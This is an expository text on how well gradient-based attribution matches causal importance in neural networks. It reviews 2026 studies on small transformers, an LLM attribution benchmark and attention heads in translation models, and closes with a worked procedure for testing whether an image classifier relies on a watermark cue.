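In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) compared gradient size with causal importance in very small transformers. Each transformer had four layers, with four heads and one MLP block per layer, for 20 components in all. The transformers learned either to reverse or to sort lists of three to seven numbers, and Ye tested them on lists of eight to eleven. For each component, Ye measured the size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights, and measured causal importance by how much accuracy fell when he or she replaced the component's output with its average.

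The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting. Across individual sorting models, it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zeros gave similar averages, 0.73 and 0.34.

Ye then picked out the components whose two rankings differed by at least six places. In the reversal models, removing two of these with low gradients lowered accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for two with high gradients. Some difference is expected because Ye used the measured effects to choose the groups.

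In the sorting models, removing one of the high-gradient components lowered performance by only 3.1 points on average, but removing them all together lowered it by 43.8. Each was dispensable on its own because others could take over. Ye puts the ratio at 14, which overstates the interaction, because removing several components would reduce performance more than removing one even if their effects just added up. The large gradients were therefore correct evidence that the models relied on the group, and the low correlation is partly due to removing components one at a time, which misses this reliance.

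These results don't carry over directly to saliency maps, which use gradients with respect to the input. Ye argues that gradients should do even worse in larger models with more redundancy. However, Ye tested only two artificial tasks and left pretrained language models for future work.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from larger models. It uses a public benchmark with 12 combinations of model and task, with models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The test keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the activations of all the others with those from a second input, and measures how much of the original logit difference remains. The score averages this over different numbers of kept components. The paper's method learns a ranking by training on nearly the same test.

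| How the components were ranked | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | about 0.25 |
| Gradient times the difference in activation | 0.46 |
| Patching one component at a time | 1.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |

The one-step gradient estimate was only a little better than a random ranking. Averaging gradients along a path nearly tripled its score and beat single-component patching, which can't account for how components interact. The learned method's rankings differed from those of the weak gradient methods mainly on MLP blocks, not attention heads.

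The learned method's lead is less clear than it looks in the table. The score can exceed 1, because replacing components that lower the logit difference raises it above its original value. A method can therefore score well by finding components that favour the answer, which aren't quite the same as the components the model relies on. Arora and colleagues also used a measure based on whether the answer stays correct, which gives more weight to small sets of components. On that measure, integrated gradients scored 0.47, their own method 0.48, and the one-step estimate 0.15.

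### A case where gradients worked

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) got useful rankings from plain gradients in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. They studied translations that depend on an earlier sentence, such as the German pronoun for "it", whose gender depends on the noun it refers to. They forced one head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen word and measured whether the model then picked the right translation more often. A full search takes thousands of these tests, so they used the gradient with respect to the attention scores to choose which to run.

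In seven settings, with models of 1 to 9 billion weights, the ranking's average precision was between 0.45 and 0.68, where 1 means that every helpful case comes first. This let the team test only the top 3% by intervention in most of their later analysis, which cut computation by more than 96%.

The results depended heavily on the choice of loss. The best loss compared the probabilities of the right and wrong words and counted only the examples that the model got wrong. The usual loss, which uses only the correct word, gave an average precision below 0.04 in six of the seven settings. Averaging over many examples also mattered, because the gradient for a single example could change sign as the attention changed.

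Maka and colleagues were looking for heads that would help if they attended more to a word. Gradients suit this search because they measure sensitivity. Some heads already attended strongly to the relevant word, yet reducing that attention hardly affected accuracy. The team's success therefore supports using gradients to find candidates, which they then tested by intervention, but it doesn't show that the model relies on heads with large gradients.

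### Testing one suspected cue

We can divide the work the same way for an image classifier. Suppose many photographs of boats in a training set carry a picture agency's watermark in one corner, and we suspect the classifier uses the watermark.

1. **Use the gradient as a lead.** Compute the gradient of the boat's lead over its closest rival for a few hundred photographs, and check whether it is unusually large at the watermark. Using the lead avoids the arbitrary part of a single logit's gradient. A bright corner is a reason to continue, but a dark one isn't a reason to stop, because the classifier may be saturated.
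2. **Replace the watermark realistically.** Use the agency's clean originals if they are available, or fill the corner with matching water or sky. As a control, make an equally large edit in another part of the background. Record both the label and the lead.
3. **Repeat this across many images.** Use photographs that the classifier has not been trained on. With 500 of them, chance alone can move a measured accuracy by up to about 4 percentage points. Also add the watermark to boats without one and to pictures of other things.

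Suppose accuracy on watermarked boats falls from 90% to 60% without the watermark, but only to 89% after the control edit. About a third of the correct answers on these pictures then depended on the watermark. If the control edit had caused the same fall, the test would have shown only that the classifier copes badly with edited pictures. Other outcomes justify other statements:

| Gradient at the watermark | Effect of removing it | What we can say |
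|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The classifier relies on the watermark in pictures like these. |
| Large | None | It is sensitive to changes there, but we have no evidence that it relies on the watermark. |
| Small | Large | It relies on the watermark, and the gradient missed this. |
| Small | None | We have no evidence of reliance on this watermark. Other cues remain untested. |

If adding the watermark to pictures of cars makes the model label them "boat", the watermark can override the visible content. If it only increases the "boat" score's lead over other labels in pictures that already show boats, the watermark is one piece of evidence among several.

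If removing a cue has no effect, the classifier may be using a second cue in its place. For example, the agency's pictures might also share a thin white border. Removing the border alone, and then both cues together, would test this. If only the joint removal has an effect, the classifier relies on the pair, and either cue is enough without the other.
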